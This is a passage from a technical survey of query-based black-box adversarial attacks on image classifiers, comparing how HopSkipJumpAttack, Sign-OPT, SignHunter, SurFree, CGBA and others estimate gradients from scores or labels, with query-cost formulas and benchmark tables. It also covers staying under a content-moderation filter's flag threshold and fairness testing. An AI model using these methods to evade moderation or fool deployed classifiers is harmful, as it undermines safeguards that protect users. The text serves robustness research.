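The factor d² arises because a random direction of length 1 has a component of about 1/√d along g. This makes a given direction √d times as likely to fall in the doubtful band and makes the useful part of the average √d times shorter. The relative error therefore grows in proportion to d, and the cosine falls with the square of that error. To keep the bound constant, h must shrink as 1/d. A guaranteed cosine of 0.9 requires h to be at most about 0.3·‖g‖/(L·d).

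Too small an h is also a problem, because bisection never lands exactly on the boundary. Suppose x is on the wrong-label side, a distance Δ from the boundary. A move of length h crosses back only if it goes more than Δ towards the boundary, and a random move typically goes only about h/√d in that direction. If h is much smaller than √d·Δ, every label comes out as +1 and the labels carry no information about the gradient direction. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) with Δ equal to a tenth of h, fewer than one direction in ten million crosses the boundary.

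HopSkipJumpAttack therefore chooses h and the bisection precision together. It sets h to 1/d of the current distance to the original image and, under the Euclidean limit, bisects until the remaining interval is 1/d^1.5 of that distance. Δ is then at most h/√d, so roughly 16% or more of the directions cross the boundary. Each query halves the interval, so this precision takes only about 18 queries for CIFAR-10 and 26 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

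Subtracting the mean sign helps when the labels are uneven. If 84% of them are +1, the mean is 0.68, and the plain average contains 0.68 times the average of the directions, which is noise. Removing this term cuts the variance of the estimate by nearly half without changing its expected direction.

The researchers tested both choices on a CIFAR-10 classifier, comparing estimates with the true gradient at six stages of the attack. They varied h from 0.01 to 100 times their proposed value. The proposed value gave the highest average cosine similarity, and subtracting the mean raised the similarity further, especially when h was badly chosen. The formula for this experiment has an extra factor of 10, so the best h may have been 10/d of the distance to the original instead of 1/d.

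However, the attack still works with a much larger h. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, increased h by several orders of magnitude on ordinary classifiers and found little change in the final distance from the original image. They adopted a value about 1,700 times the original h for a CIFAR-10 image. The bound is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that all the doubtful directions shift the average the same wrong way.

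Rounding to 8 bits would also erase a step of the original size h, because the step changes each pixel value by only about 0.000006 at a distance of 1 from the starting CIFAR-10 image.

### The price of seeing only signs

The earlier derivation for scores needs one change. Suppose that x is exactly on the boundary, h is small and the directions are Gaussian, and let aᵢ be the component of uᵢ along g. With scores, each direction contributes aᵢ² to the useful part of the estimate (in units of ‖g‖), which averages 1. With signs it contributes |aᵢ|, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The perpendicular part has a length of about √(d/k) in both cases, because multiplying an independent Gaussian number by +1 or −1 does not change its distribution. The cosine similarity is therefore

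cos ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2k)) ≈ √(2k/(πd)) for k much smaller than d

With scores, the cosine similarity was √(k/d), so using only signs multiplies it by 0.80. Reaching the same similarity with signs takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions. For Inception v3 and 100 directions, the cosine similarity falls from 0.019 to 0.015.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* gives the exact average for perpendicular directions:

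E[cos] = √k · Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d + 1)/2))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large d, the formula again gives √(2k/(πd)). Signs along d perpendicular directions give a cosine similarity of only 0.80, whereas scores along the same directions would give the whole gradient. Using signs instead of scores therefore multiplies the number of directions needed by more than 1.57 when k is close to d and the score-based method solves for the gradient instead of averaging.

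Bisection takes up the largest share of queries early in an attack, because HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100·√t directions in iteration t. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the first iteration takes 126 queries for bisection and estimation, while forward differences of scores would need about 65 for the same accuracy. By iteration 25, HopSkipJumpAttack takes 526 queries and forward differences would need 319, a ratio of 1.65. When h is small and the scores are exact, the paired estimator needs more queries than the label-based method for the same accuracy, because it uses two per direction.

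Later attacks, including CGBA, use the same estimator. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies it in a latent space, a compressed representation of images with fewer dimensions to search.

### When the labels themselves are random

Some classifiers give different labels for the same input, for instance because they add random noise as a defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the cosine formula to such models:

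E[cos] ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(k·μ²))

Here μ is the average of φ·a, the observed sign times the direction's component along g. It measures how much a single query reveals. If the boundary is sharp but each sign is wrong with probability q,

μ = (1 − 2q) · √(2/π) · exp(−Δ²/(2h²))

The directions are Gaussian, so h is the typical change along g. The paper's main text has a misprint in the exponent, and this form follows from the derivation in its appendix. With q = 0 and Δ = 0, the formula gives the previous result.

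Solving for k gives the number of directions needed for a target cosine similarity C:

k ≈ (d − 1)/μ² · C²/(1 − C²)

Wrong signs thus multiply the number of directions needed, k, by 1/(1 − 2q)². This factor is 1.23 at q = 5%, 4 at 25% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information. k also grows quickly with the distance Δ from the boundary. Without subtracting the mean, Δ = h multiplies k by 2.7, and Δ = 3h multiplies it by about 8,000.

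A classifier that draws its label at random from its own probabilities has a gradual boundary. If the chance of a wrong label rises from 0 to 1 over a width w, and h is much smaller than w, then μ is about 2h/w. Halving h then quadruples the number of directions required. At h = w/100, the program needs about 1,600 times as many directions as with a sharp boundary. PopSkipJump therefore uses a much larger h, but h can't be too large, because the boundary is curved and the S-shaped function that the method assumes for the label probabilities fits only over a limited range.

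HopSkipJumpAttack is much more sensitive to a 5% rate of wrong answers than the formula suggests. On MNIST, replacing 5% of labels with random other labels made its median final distance 3.5 times as large. The weak point is bisection, where one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. With two classes, a 5% error rate and 15 queries per bisection, at least one answer is wrong more than half the time.

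PopSkipJump replaces bisection with a Bayesian search. It keeps a probability distribution over the boundary's position, its steepness and the error rate, and queries the point where the label should be most informative. It stops searching when another search query would save less than one query in the gradient estimate, then uses the formula to choose k. With 5% of labels replaced, its median distance rose by only 5%, and it used 25% more queries than without noise. Repeating each HopSkipJumpAttack query three times and taking a majority vote used over twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still gave a larger distance.

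The exact choice of k may matter less than the formula suggests. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack with up to five times as many directions per iteration on a classifier without noise, each iteration made more progress, but the distance after a given total number of queries hardly changed.

### Sampling off the boundary on purpose

Some attackers have reason to stay on one side of the boundary. A content-moderation service, for example, may suspend an account that submits too many flagged images. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) therefore move the centre of the random directions into the region the filter accepts. They give the rarer, flagged answers more weight, which has the same effect as subtracting the mean sign.

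The formulas above show why this works. With Δ = h, only 16% of queries land on the flagged side, compared with 50% on the boundary. With the mean subtracted, matching the accuracy of an estimate made on the boundary takes about 1.45 times as many queries in total, but fewer than half as many flagged ones.

One test counted each flagged query as 1,000 accepted ones. For the same weighted query total, the new estimator reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance on a vision transformer from 22.46 to 11.28. The calculation assumes that the boundary is locally flat, which Salmani and colleagues warn may not hold for some models.

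### Turning labels into a distance

Ray-search attacks such as Sign-OPT instead use labels to compute a continuous function D(v), the distance from the original image to the nearest misclassified point in direction v. They try to find the direction that minimizes this distance.

For the bank's applicant at (0.5, 0.4), raising debt alone by 0.025 reaches the boundary, so D(0, 1) = 0.025. Lowering income alone reaches it after a change of 0.033. The shortest route is along (−0.6, 0.8), with D = 0.02, and the approval probability falls fastest in this direction.

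Bisection along the ray measures D, and its remaining uncertainty acts as the output error e. A program can therefore use ordinary finite differences:

(D(v + h·u) − D(v)) / h

Each further query halves e, so an accurate value of D takes fairly few queries, but every direction needs its own bisection. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives figures of tens of queries per value and about 20,000 for a whole attack. If the ray crosses several boundaries, bisection can also miss the nearest one, so the program first has to scan the ray in small steps.

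Sign-OPT needs only one query per direction. It tests the new direction v + h·u at the old distance D(v). If the classifier gets that point wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction and D has fallen; otherwise, D has risen. In the bank example, tilting the direction (0, 1) slightly towards lower income gives an approval probability of 0.4993 at a distance of 0.025, so the bank refuses and the tilt is an improvement.

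Averaging the directions with these signs estimates the gradient of D as accurately as it estimated g before. If a bisection takes 20 queries, measuring k exact slopes takes about 20k queries, while an equally accurate estimate from signs takes about 1.57k, or 13 times fewer. In experiments on three image datasets, Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT used 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best existing attacks. Each iteration still has to measure D at the new direction, which reduces the saving.

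They also tried finding the shortest vector that agrees with every observed sign by a set margin. It performed about as well as the plain average, as we would expect when k is much smaller than d, because the random directions are then nearly perpendicular.

Their convergence theorem bounds the gradient of D after T iterations by a constant times (√d/√T + d/√k). The second term does not shrink as the attack continues. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 directions, it is 217 before multiplying by the unknown constant, so the theorem guarantees little at practical sample sizes.

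### Flipping signs

When the perturbation limit applies to each component, an attacker can restrict the search to directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. The RayS attack searches these directions without estimating a gradient. It starts with all entries at +1 and flips the signs of whole blocks, keeping a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. It then repeats with smaller blocks.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argue that such attacks nevertheless approximate the sign of the gradient, the direction that FGSM uses. Their first theorem concerns random vectors of +1 and −1. The chance that at least one of n vectors has a cosine similarity of ζ or more with the gradient is at least 1 − p if

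n ≥ ln(1/p) · exp(C·d·ζ²)

for some constant C of at least 1. With C = 1, a 50% chance of reaching 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image requires about 15 trillion vectors. Averaging signs at the boundary reaches the same similarity with about 49 directions. The theorem shows that a good direction exists among enough random ones, but RayS does not draw its directions independently at random.

The second theorem covers the block search. Let s be the sign vector of the gradient of the loss, v the final direction, G the largest allowed size of a gradient component, and ω the accumulated relative error from choosing the wrong blocks. Then

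s·v ≥ (‖∇J‖₁/G) · (1 − ω)

where ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the components. If the average component is a tenth of G and every block choice is perfect, the theorem guarantees 55% correct signs. It guarantees nothing useful once ω reaches 1, and it does not limit ω itself.

Liu and colleagues' DPAttack changes both the starting direction and the blocks. To choose the starting direction, it splits the image into small squares and measures how strongly each frequency varies across them. It then draws random noise with the same variances and keeps only the signs, all without queries. Each connected run of equal signs becomes a block that is flipped as a whole, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 blocks on ImageNet instead of about 150,000 pixel values.

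Three further theorems support these choices, but the measurements only partly confirm their assumptions. One theorem shows that the starting direction agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance if the frequencies that vary most in the image are also those to which the model is most sensitive. The correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 for brightness on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The other two theorems, which concern the search by runs, assume that neighbouring gradient components tend to share a sign. However, among the largest 2% of components, stretches of equal sign averaged only about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in transformers.

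The attack still did well. The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded when each component could change by at most 0.05. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two flips at a time.

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
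| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The HopSkipJumpAttack results look too low, because in its original paper the attack reached a median change of 0.017 per component on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, which implies success on more than half of the images at a limit of 0.05.

DPAttack's lead over ADBA is large only when queries are few, and much of it may not come from approximating the gradient. A version of DPAttack with a fixed square size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries. That is too few queries to learn much about 150,000 signs, so the starting pattern alone must have fooled the model on many of these images. With 500 queries on a vision transformer, DPAttack's starting pattern did no better than setting every sign to +1 when both used ADBA's fixed blocks (both 75.5%). Also using DPAttack's blocks raised success to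 85.5%.

*GuidedRay* (2026) keeps the block flipping of RayS for targeted attacks but starts the search from varied directions, which it generates from different reference images and altered versions of them.

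## How much gradient error a search for adversarial examples can tolerate

A search can make progress with a very inaccurate gradient estimate if it takes small steps and the errors of successive estimates are independent. In theory, progress per query then hardly depends on how many directions each estimate uses. How much error an attack can tolerate depends mainly on how far the permitted change exceeds the smallest change that would fool the model. An attack can tolerate a lot of error against ordinary image classifiers but little against models trained to resist attacks.

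### When an estimate points downhill

Suppose a search tries to lower f by moving against the estimate ĝ. (Raising a loss works the same way with the sign reversed.) A small enough step lowers f whenever the inner product ĝ·g is positive. The limit that Berahas and colleagues place on the error vector guarantees this:

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ θ·‖g‖, with θ < 1

The dot product ĝ·g equals ‖g‖² + (ĝ − g)·g. The second term is at least −θ‖g‖², so ĝ·g is at least (1 − θ)‖g‖². A step of −ĝ/L then lowers f by at least (1 − θ²)·‖g‖²/(2L). With θ = 0.5, this is 75% of the decrease that an exact gradient guarantees.

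A program cannot check the condition directly because ‖g‖ is unknown. Berahas and colleagues describe some methods that estimate ‖g‖ first and others that instead require ‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ κ·α·‖ĝ‖, where α is the step size and κ is a constant. With this requirement, the estimates have to become more accurate as the steps shrink.

The condition is stricter than a search needs, since it also limits errors in length. Suppose the search moves a distance α directly against ĝ, and the cosine similarity between ĝ and g is c. The slope in that direction is −c‖g‖, and curvature can take back at most L·α²/2, so

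decrease ≥ α·c·‖g‖ − L·α²/2

This is positive for any step shorter than 2c‖g‖/L. The best step is c‖g‖/L, which gives

decrease ≥ c²·‖g‖²/(2L)

Any positive cosine similarity therefore guarantees some progress, but the guaranteed amount is proportional to the square of the similarity. For the bank's model with L = 1, an exact gradient guarantees a decrease of 0.125. The earlier estimate from two random directions, with c = 0.97, guarantees 0.119, while the estimate from the first direction alone, with c = 0.18, guarantees only 0.004.

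### Progress per query

A gradient estimate from k random directions has a squared cosine similarity of about k/d with the true gradient, so the guaranteed decrease from one step is about k·‖g‖²/(2Ld), or ‖g‖²/(2Ld) per direction regardless of k. A search can therefore take many rough steps or a few accurate ones and make about the same progress for the same number of queries.

The next table shows this for d = 268,203, with perpendicular directions so that the average of c² is exactly k/d.

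| Directions per step k | Cosine similarity | Steps that match one exact step | Directions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 268,203 | 268,203 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 2,682 | 268,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 27 | about 268,000 |
| 268,203 | 1 | 1 | 268,203 |

Rough steps work because their errors partly cancel. If the gradient stays the same for N steps, the parts of the steps that point along it add up to N times the size of one, while independent errors add up to only about √N times the size of one. In the NES attack on Inception v3, each signed step had a cosine similarity of about 0.008 with the gradient. If the gradient had stayed constant, the sum of the median attack's 231 steps would have had a similarity of about 0.12. The real figure was probably lower, because the gradient changes direction as the image changes.

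This may also explain why HopSkipJumpAttack did hardly any better for the same number of queries when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used more directions per iteration.

The equivalence assumes that all queries go into the estimates. If each step also takes b other queries, only k/(k + b) of the queries measure slopes. Forward differences have b = 1, for the query at x itself, so with a single direction per step only half the queries measure slopes. With 20 queries of bisection per step, using one direction gives about 5% of the possible progress per query, and using 100 gives 83%. It therefore helps to choose k well above b, but raising it further adds little. Salmani and colleagues extend this balance to cases where some queries count more than others, adjusting both the boundary search and the gradient estimation to minimize the weighted total. A large k can also save time, because a program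 can send all the queries for one estimate together but has to take the steps one after another.

A fixed step size is another problem. The best step for an exact gradient, ‖g‖/L, is 52 times as long as the best step for an estimate with c = 0.019, and about 26 times as long as the longest step guaranteed to help. If the search moves by a fixed multiple of a Gaussian average, that multiple must be reduced even more, by a factor of d/k relative to an exact gradient, because the estimate itself is √(d/k) times too long. With k = 1, this is the d-fold reduction that Berahas and colleagues cite as a drawback of such methods.

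Noise limits how small a useful step can be. With ‖g‖ = 0.5, L = 1 and 100 directions, each step on the image classifier guarantees a decrease of only about 0.00005. 32-bit outputs can show a change that small, but outputs rounded to three decimals cannot, so a search that keeps only steps with a visible improvement would soon stall.

Curvature can help or hurt rough steps. If the gradient turns quickly, steps must be short and earlier steps soon point the wrong way. However, L is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and a random direction has roughly the average curvature. If f has curvature L along 1% of its axes and none along the rest, a step in a random direction can be 100 times longer than the formula allows and gain 100 times as much. The formula therefore compares the guaranteed progress of rough and accurate steps, and their actual progress can be very different.

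### Steps that use only signs

An FGSM step with every sign right changes the output by about R·‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the gradient's components. A wrong sign subtracts its component's contribution instead of adding it. If a share p of the signs is right, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the size of the components, the gain is on average

(2p − 1)·R·‖g‖₁

With half the signs right, the step gains nothing. With 60% it gains a fifth of the maximum, and with 75% it gains half.

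This gives a simple estimate of how many wrong signs an attack can afford. Let R₀ be the smallest limit at which a step with perfect signs would change the label. At a larger limit R, and as long as the model is roughly linear over that distance, the attack needs

p ≥ (1 + R₀/R)/2

An attack whose perturbation limit is only just large enough to succeed needs every gradient sign to be right, but if the limit is ten times larger, 55% is enough.

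Ilyas and colleagues measured the effect of wrong gradient signs on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They computed the true gradient, set a chosen share of the signs correctly and the rest at random, and took a single step with R = 0.05. With a random 20% of the signs set correctly, the classifier got more than 60% of the altered images wrong.

The result is less extreme than "20% correct" suggests. Half of the random signs were right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct. The limit on the change was also large, at 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels in an 8-bit image. By the formula, the step gained as much as a step with every sign correct and R = 0.01, or about two and a half levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had changed GoogLeNet's classification with a shift of about one level. At a limit of 4/255, the same share of correct signs would gain only as much as a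 perfect step of less than one level. The 60% of photographs misclassified may also include some that the classifier got wrong before any change, or would have got wrong with random noise of the same size.

An attacker would still need many queries to get 60% of the signs right in one estimate. If the slopes are equal in size and d = 268,203, this takes about 17,000 Gaussian directions. Measuring 20% of the inputs one at a time and guessing the signs of the rest takes about 54,000 queries. The median NES attack used 5,775 directions in total across its many steps, and it had the harder task of reaching a particular class.

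The size of the components matters too. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the test on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, setting the signs of the largest components correctly. With the top 30% correct, each of the three networks misclassified about 70% of the images. If the components followed a Gaussian distribution, the top 30% would account for 58% of ‖g‖₁, so getting their signs right would gain almost twice as much as getting a random 30% right. The advantage is smaller when the components are more alike in size, as Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found them to be in their networks.

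### SignHunter

If a step needs only signs, a search can look for them directly. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's attack, SignHunter, uses scores but never computes a gradient component. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a vector s of +1s and −1s, and query the loss at x + R·s.
2. Flip all the signs, query again, and keep the flip if the loss rises.
3. Do the same for the first half of the signs, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single inputs.

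An attacker with R = 0.02 wants to lower the approval probability of the bank's applicant from 0.51. The starting signs (+1, +1) give 0.508. Flipping both gives 0.512, so the attack restores the original signs. Flipping only the sign for income gives (−1, +1) and a probability of 0.496, and the bank refuses the applicant. The attack can stop there because its test point is already an adversarial example.

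Here the finite difference covers the whole permitted change, so h equals R. This makes rounding much less of a problem than with h = 0.001. It also means the attack measures the average slope over the distance it will move, rather than the gradient at x.

Flipping the signs in a block shows which of two sign patterns gives the larger sum of slopes. The search therefore keeps the pattern that is right for the majority of the block's inputs, weighted by the size of their slopes. Flipping a large block can correct many signs at once. If all slopes have the same size and the starting vector is right in exactly the first half of the inputs, at most three flips make every sign right, whereas testing inputs one at a time would take d + 1 queries.

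When finite differences are accurate, a complete pass does at least as well as FGSM with the true gradient. But for d = 268,203, a complete pass would take about a million queries, roughly four times as many as a forward-difference gradient, because the number of blocks doubles at each level. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also cite a lower bound for an easier problem, in which each query returns the exact number of wrong signs. Finding every sign still takes at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries in that problem, or about 14,900 here.

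SignHunter needs far fewer queries in practice because it stops at the first success. On a standard MNIST network it took 12 queries on average. Twelve queries allow at most eleven decisions about which signs to flip, far too few to learn all 784 signs, so coarse patterns must have been enough to fool this network at the permitted perturbation size. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries per image, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly report that SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the best earlier attacks combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries.

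### Searching without a gradient estimate

Some researchers argue that attackers should not use queries to estimate gradients at all, because a query at x + h·u with a small h only measures a slope, while a query farther along u could find a better input.

SimBA uses the model's scores to decide which steps to keep. It picks a direction from a set of perpendicular directions and tries a step forwards along it, then a step backwards if the first doesn't improve the score. If neither step improves the score, it moves on to the next direction.

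SimBA is similar to gradient estimation, because an estimate from a single random direction u is a multiple of u, so following it also means stepping forwards or backwards along u. Unlike an estimator, SimBA keeps its test point as the new input when the test succeeds. On a function with curvature L in every direction, SimBA with the best fixed step makes about as much progress per query as an estimator that uses one direction per step, and just under half as much as one that uses many. The objection to wasted queries is therefore weak in this idealized case.

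SimBA does much worse when the limit applies to each component and SimBA changes one pixel at a time. After 100 successful steps, it has changed at most 100 of the d inputs, so it has the same disadvantage as the coordinate method when compared with random directions.

Square Attack also tests changes to the image directly instead of estimating a gradient, but it changes many pixels per query. It picks a square window at a random position, sets the change in each colour throughout the window to +R or −R, the largest change allowed, and keeps the new pattern if the score improves. The attack does not need a step size h, and it avoids the errors that a flat or jagged score near x causes in finite differences with a small h.

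*SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, concludes that on neural networks, gradient estimation does better when the aim is to make the change as small as possible, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better under a fixed limit, especially one on each component. This fits the argument above, because a large, coarse change may already be enough under a generous fixed limit, while shrinking a change to its minimum requires a more exact direction. Gradient-free attacks also work on models that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees.

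### Random planes and estimated normals

The dispute is sharpest when the attacker sees only the model's predicted label, because each gradient estimate then takes many queries, during which the distance to the original image does not shrink. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) shows that the progress of earlier attacks repeatedly plateaus for this reason. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, uses 100 queries on its first estimate before it moves. The paper's own attack, also called SurFree, does not estimate gradients and reduces the distance faster over the first few hundred to a thousand queries. It remains competitive with more queries.

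SurFree starts from a point on the decision boundary and draws a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original image to that point. In the plane defined by the line and the new direction, the attack searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the boundary point. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original image than the boundary point is, so any misclassified point among them is an improvement.

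The semicircle is a good choice because lines from its two ends to any point on it meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, it therefore crosses the semicircle at the boundary point closest to the original image within that plane. For the bank's applicant at (0.5, 0.4), raising debt alone reaches the boundary at (0.5, 0.425), which is 0.025 away. The semicircle between these two points meets the boundary at (0.488, 0.416), which is 0.02 away from the applicant. With only two inputs there is only one plane, so a single search finds the nearest point overall.

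A random plane through an image usually contains little of the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) keeps the semicircular search but chooses the plane using a gradient estimate. It estimates the normal from labels and searches the plane that contains this estimate. The semicircular search finds a boundary point whatever the curvature of the boundary, whereas an attack that moves along an estimated normal may not. A variant called CGBA-H handles targeted attacks.

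A flat boundary shows what the estimate is worth. Let ψ be the angle between the attack's current direction and the true normal. The current distance is then 1/cos ψ times the smallest possible distance. Searching one plane multiplies sin²ψ by 1 − a², where a is the cosine similarity between the plane's second direction and the part of the normal that the attack has not yet found. In m dimensions, a² averages about 1/m for a random direction. For an estimate from k labels it is about

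a² ≈ (1 + (2/π)·(k − 1)·sin²ψ)/m

The next table applies these formulas to an attack that starts at 10 times the smallest distance. It assumes that the normal lies in a subspace of 28 by 28 colour images (m = 2,352), that each semicircle takes 10 queries, and that the second method uses 90 labels for each estimate. The values are calculated distances, not measurements of SurFree and CGBA, and are given as multiples of the smallest distance.

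| Queries | Random planes | Estimated normals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Random planes do better only until the first estimate is complete. Estimation helps here because searching each plane takes 10 queries, which makes it worthwhile to choose a good one. In general, it helps when the number of queries per semicircle times sin²ψ is greater than about 1.6. With 10 queries per semicircle, the estimates stop helping once the attack is within about 9% of the smallest distance, because by then they mostly point in the attack's current direction. With 2 queries per semicircle, they stop helping at about twice the smallest distance.

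These numbers would change if the boundary were curved or if some searches failed. SurFree's early lead in the experiments was over attacks that do not search along a semicircle, so it does not show that gradient estimates are useless to an attack that does.

Gesny, Giboulot and Furon (2024) analysed this trade-off in *When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* According to ScioWire's summary, they derive how fast CGBA and SurFree are each expected to reduce the distance. From these rates they calculate the minimum number of estimation queries CGBA needs at each iteration so that it should beat SurFree with the same total number of queries. They also compare both attacks with GeoDA, which relies on the estimated normal alone, on MNIST.

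*GSBAK* (2025) applies the geometric approach to attacks with access to the model's scores. It uses gradient estimates both to find a good first boundary point and to move along the boundary, and aims to change a classifier's top K predictions rather than only the first. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) proposes a gradient-free evolutionary attack that sees only the predicted label, and compares it with CGBA, including its running time.

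### A comparison with equal queries

One comparison supports using gradient estimates when scores are available and queries are few. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, ran six attacks inside a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in a series of steps. Each attack altered the model's latent representation of a photograph six times, at the start and after each of five denoising steps. It could use up to 60 or 120 queries each time, or at most 360 or 720 per image.

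The table shows the average accuracy of eleven classifiers on the resulting images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The classifiers got 89.4% of the original photographs right.

| Attack | How it chooses a change | 360 queries | 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SignSGD | signs of forward differences along random directions | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| NES | signs of paired differences along random directions | 24.2% | 12.6% |
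| SignHunter | flips blocks of signs | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandit | updates a running guess at the gradient | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | changes random squares | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | changes one latent value at a time | 79.6% | 70.8% |

The four attacks that estimate a gradient or its signs did best. ZO-SignSGD gets almost twice as many directions as NES from the same number of queries, which may explain its small lead. SimBA did poorly, as we would expect from an attack that changes single values under a limit on each component.

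The ranking seems to conflict with *SoK*'s conclusion that gradient-free attacks do better under such limits, but differences in the setting could explain this. Square Attack's windows suit the way image classifiers respond to pixels, and a square in the latent representation may not have the same effect. Each step also had very few queries, and its limit applied to the latent values, with no limit on the final change in the pixels.

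Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tested a version of HopSkipJumpAttack in the same latent space. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for ZO-SignSGD. The attack did worse with more queries, leaving accuracy at 45.2% after 7,200. HopSkipJumpAttack ends very close to the decision boundary, and many of its images returned to their original class when saved with 8 bits per colour.

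### Robustly trained models

Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, makes the model harder to fool with small changes and so raises R₀. Evaluations of such models often also use a smaller R. Both differences reduce the share of wrong signs that an attack can tolerate.

Suppose that a step with every gradient sign right would fool an ordinary classifier by changing each input by one brightness level, and that the limit is 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13 levels. The attack then needs about 54% of the signs to be right. With d = 268,203 inputs and slopes of equal size, an estimate from about 2,600 Gaussian directions achieves this. If fooling a robust classifier instead requires a perfect step of three levels and the limit is four, the attack needs 87.5% of the signs to be right, which takes about 355,000 directions. Measuring all 268,203 inputs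 separately then takes fewer measurements and gets every sign right if the outputs are accurate.

*RobustBlack* (2024) tested recent black-box attacks on defended ImageNet models and found that even advanced attacks struggled. It also points out that other researchers still tend to evaluate black-box attacks with large perturbation limits, small networks and undefended models. The benchmark RobustBench recommends stronger models and a limit of 4/255, which is less than a third of the limit in the sign experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

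Other results are more favourable to attackers. SignHunter achieved the highest success rate on two public challenges for black-box attacks, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also tested it on adversarially trained models. In the diffusion experiments, ZO-SignSGD lowered the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers from 83.2% to 15.5% with 360 queries and to 9.6% with 720. However, these attacks did not limit the final change in the pixels, whereas adversarial training usually protects against small changes. The researchers ran only one of the six attacks, ZO-SignSGD, on these four models, so the experiment does not show whether gradient estimates still give better results on them.

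*Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) presents a comparison of several families of attack. Ughi and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with and without adversarial training. They compared a gradient-estimating attack with a genetic algorithm, two attacks that search among the extreme permitted changes (one of them Square Attack), and BOBYQA. BOBYQA is a general-purpose solver that fits a simple model to past outputs and uses it to choose the next point. Royer highlights how well it performed, even though people normally use it for at most a few hundred variables and these images have 3,072. To make it work at this size, Ughi and colleagues varied only a random subset of the inputs at a time and refined the changes from coarse to fine.

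High success rates in the laboratory may not carry over to commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites published success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but reports that direct attacks on cloud services were less effective than such papers suggest. It attributes the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers evaluate attacks.

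## Estimated gradients in the search for discriminatory inputs

Fairness testers who cannot see a model's weights can use forward differences in place of its gradient and find about as many discriminatory instances. This works well on tabular data, where there are few attributes and the search changes them in whole steps. However, the estimates take one query per attribute, and some newer methods find more instances without using gradients.

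### ADF and EIDIG

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a white-box method called ADF. It tries to find as many discriminatory instances as possible so that developers can retrain the model on them. ADF codes every attribute, including categories such as occupation, as an integer and changes attributes in steps of 1.

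The search has two phases. The global phase looks for discriminatory instances in many different parts of the data:

1. Group the dataset into clusters and take starting inputs x from each cluster in turn.
2. Try every other value of the protected attributes. If one of them changes the label, x is a discriminatory instance and the search for this input ends.
3. Otherwise, choose the variant x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
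4. Compute the gradient of the loss at both x and x′. Wherever the two gradients agree in sign on a non-protected attribute, move that attribute by 1 in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Return any value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value, and repeat from step 2, up to ten times.

Suppose the bank's model gives an applicant a score of 0.60, and 0.58 if the applicant's gender is switched. The bank approves both versions. The global phase makes the same changes to both, so they still differ only in gender, and lowers their scores until one is perhaps 0.51 and the other 0.49. If an attribute's two slopes have opposite signs, changing it would move one version closer to the boundary and the other further away, so ADF does not change it.

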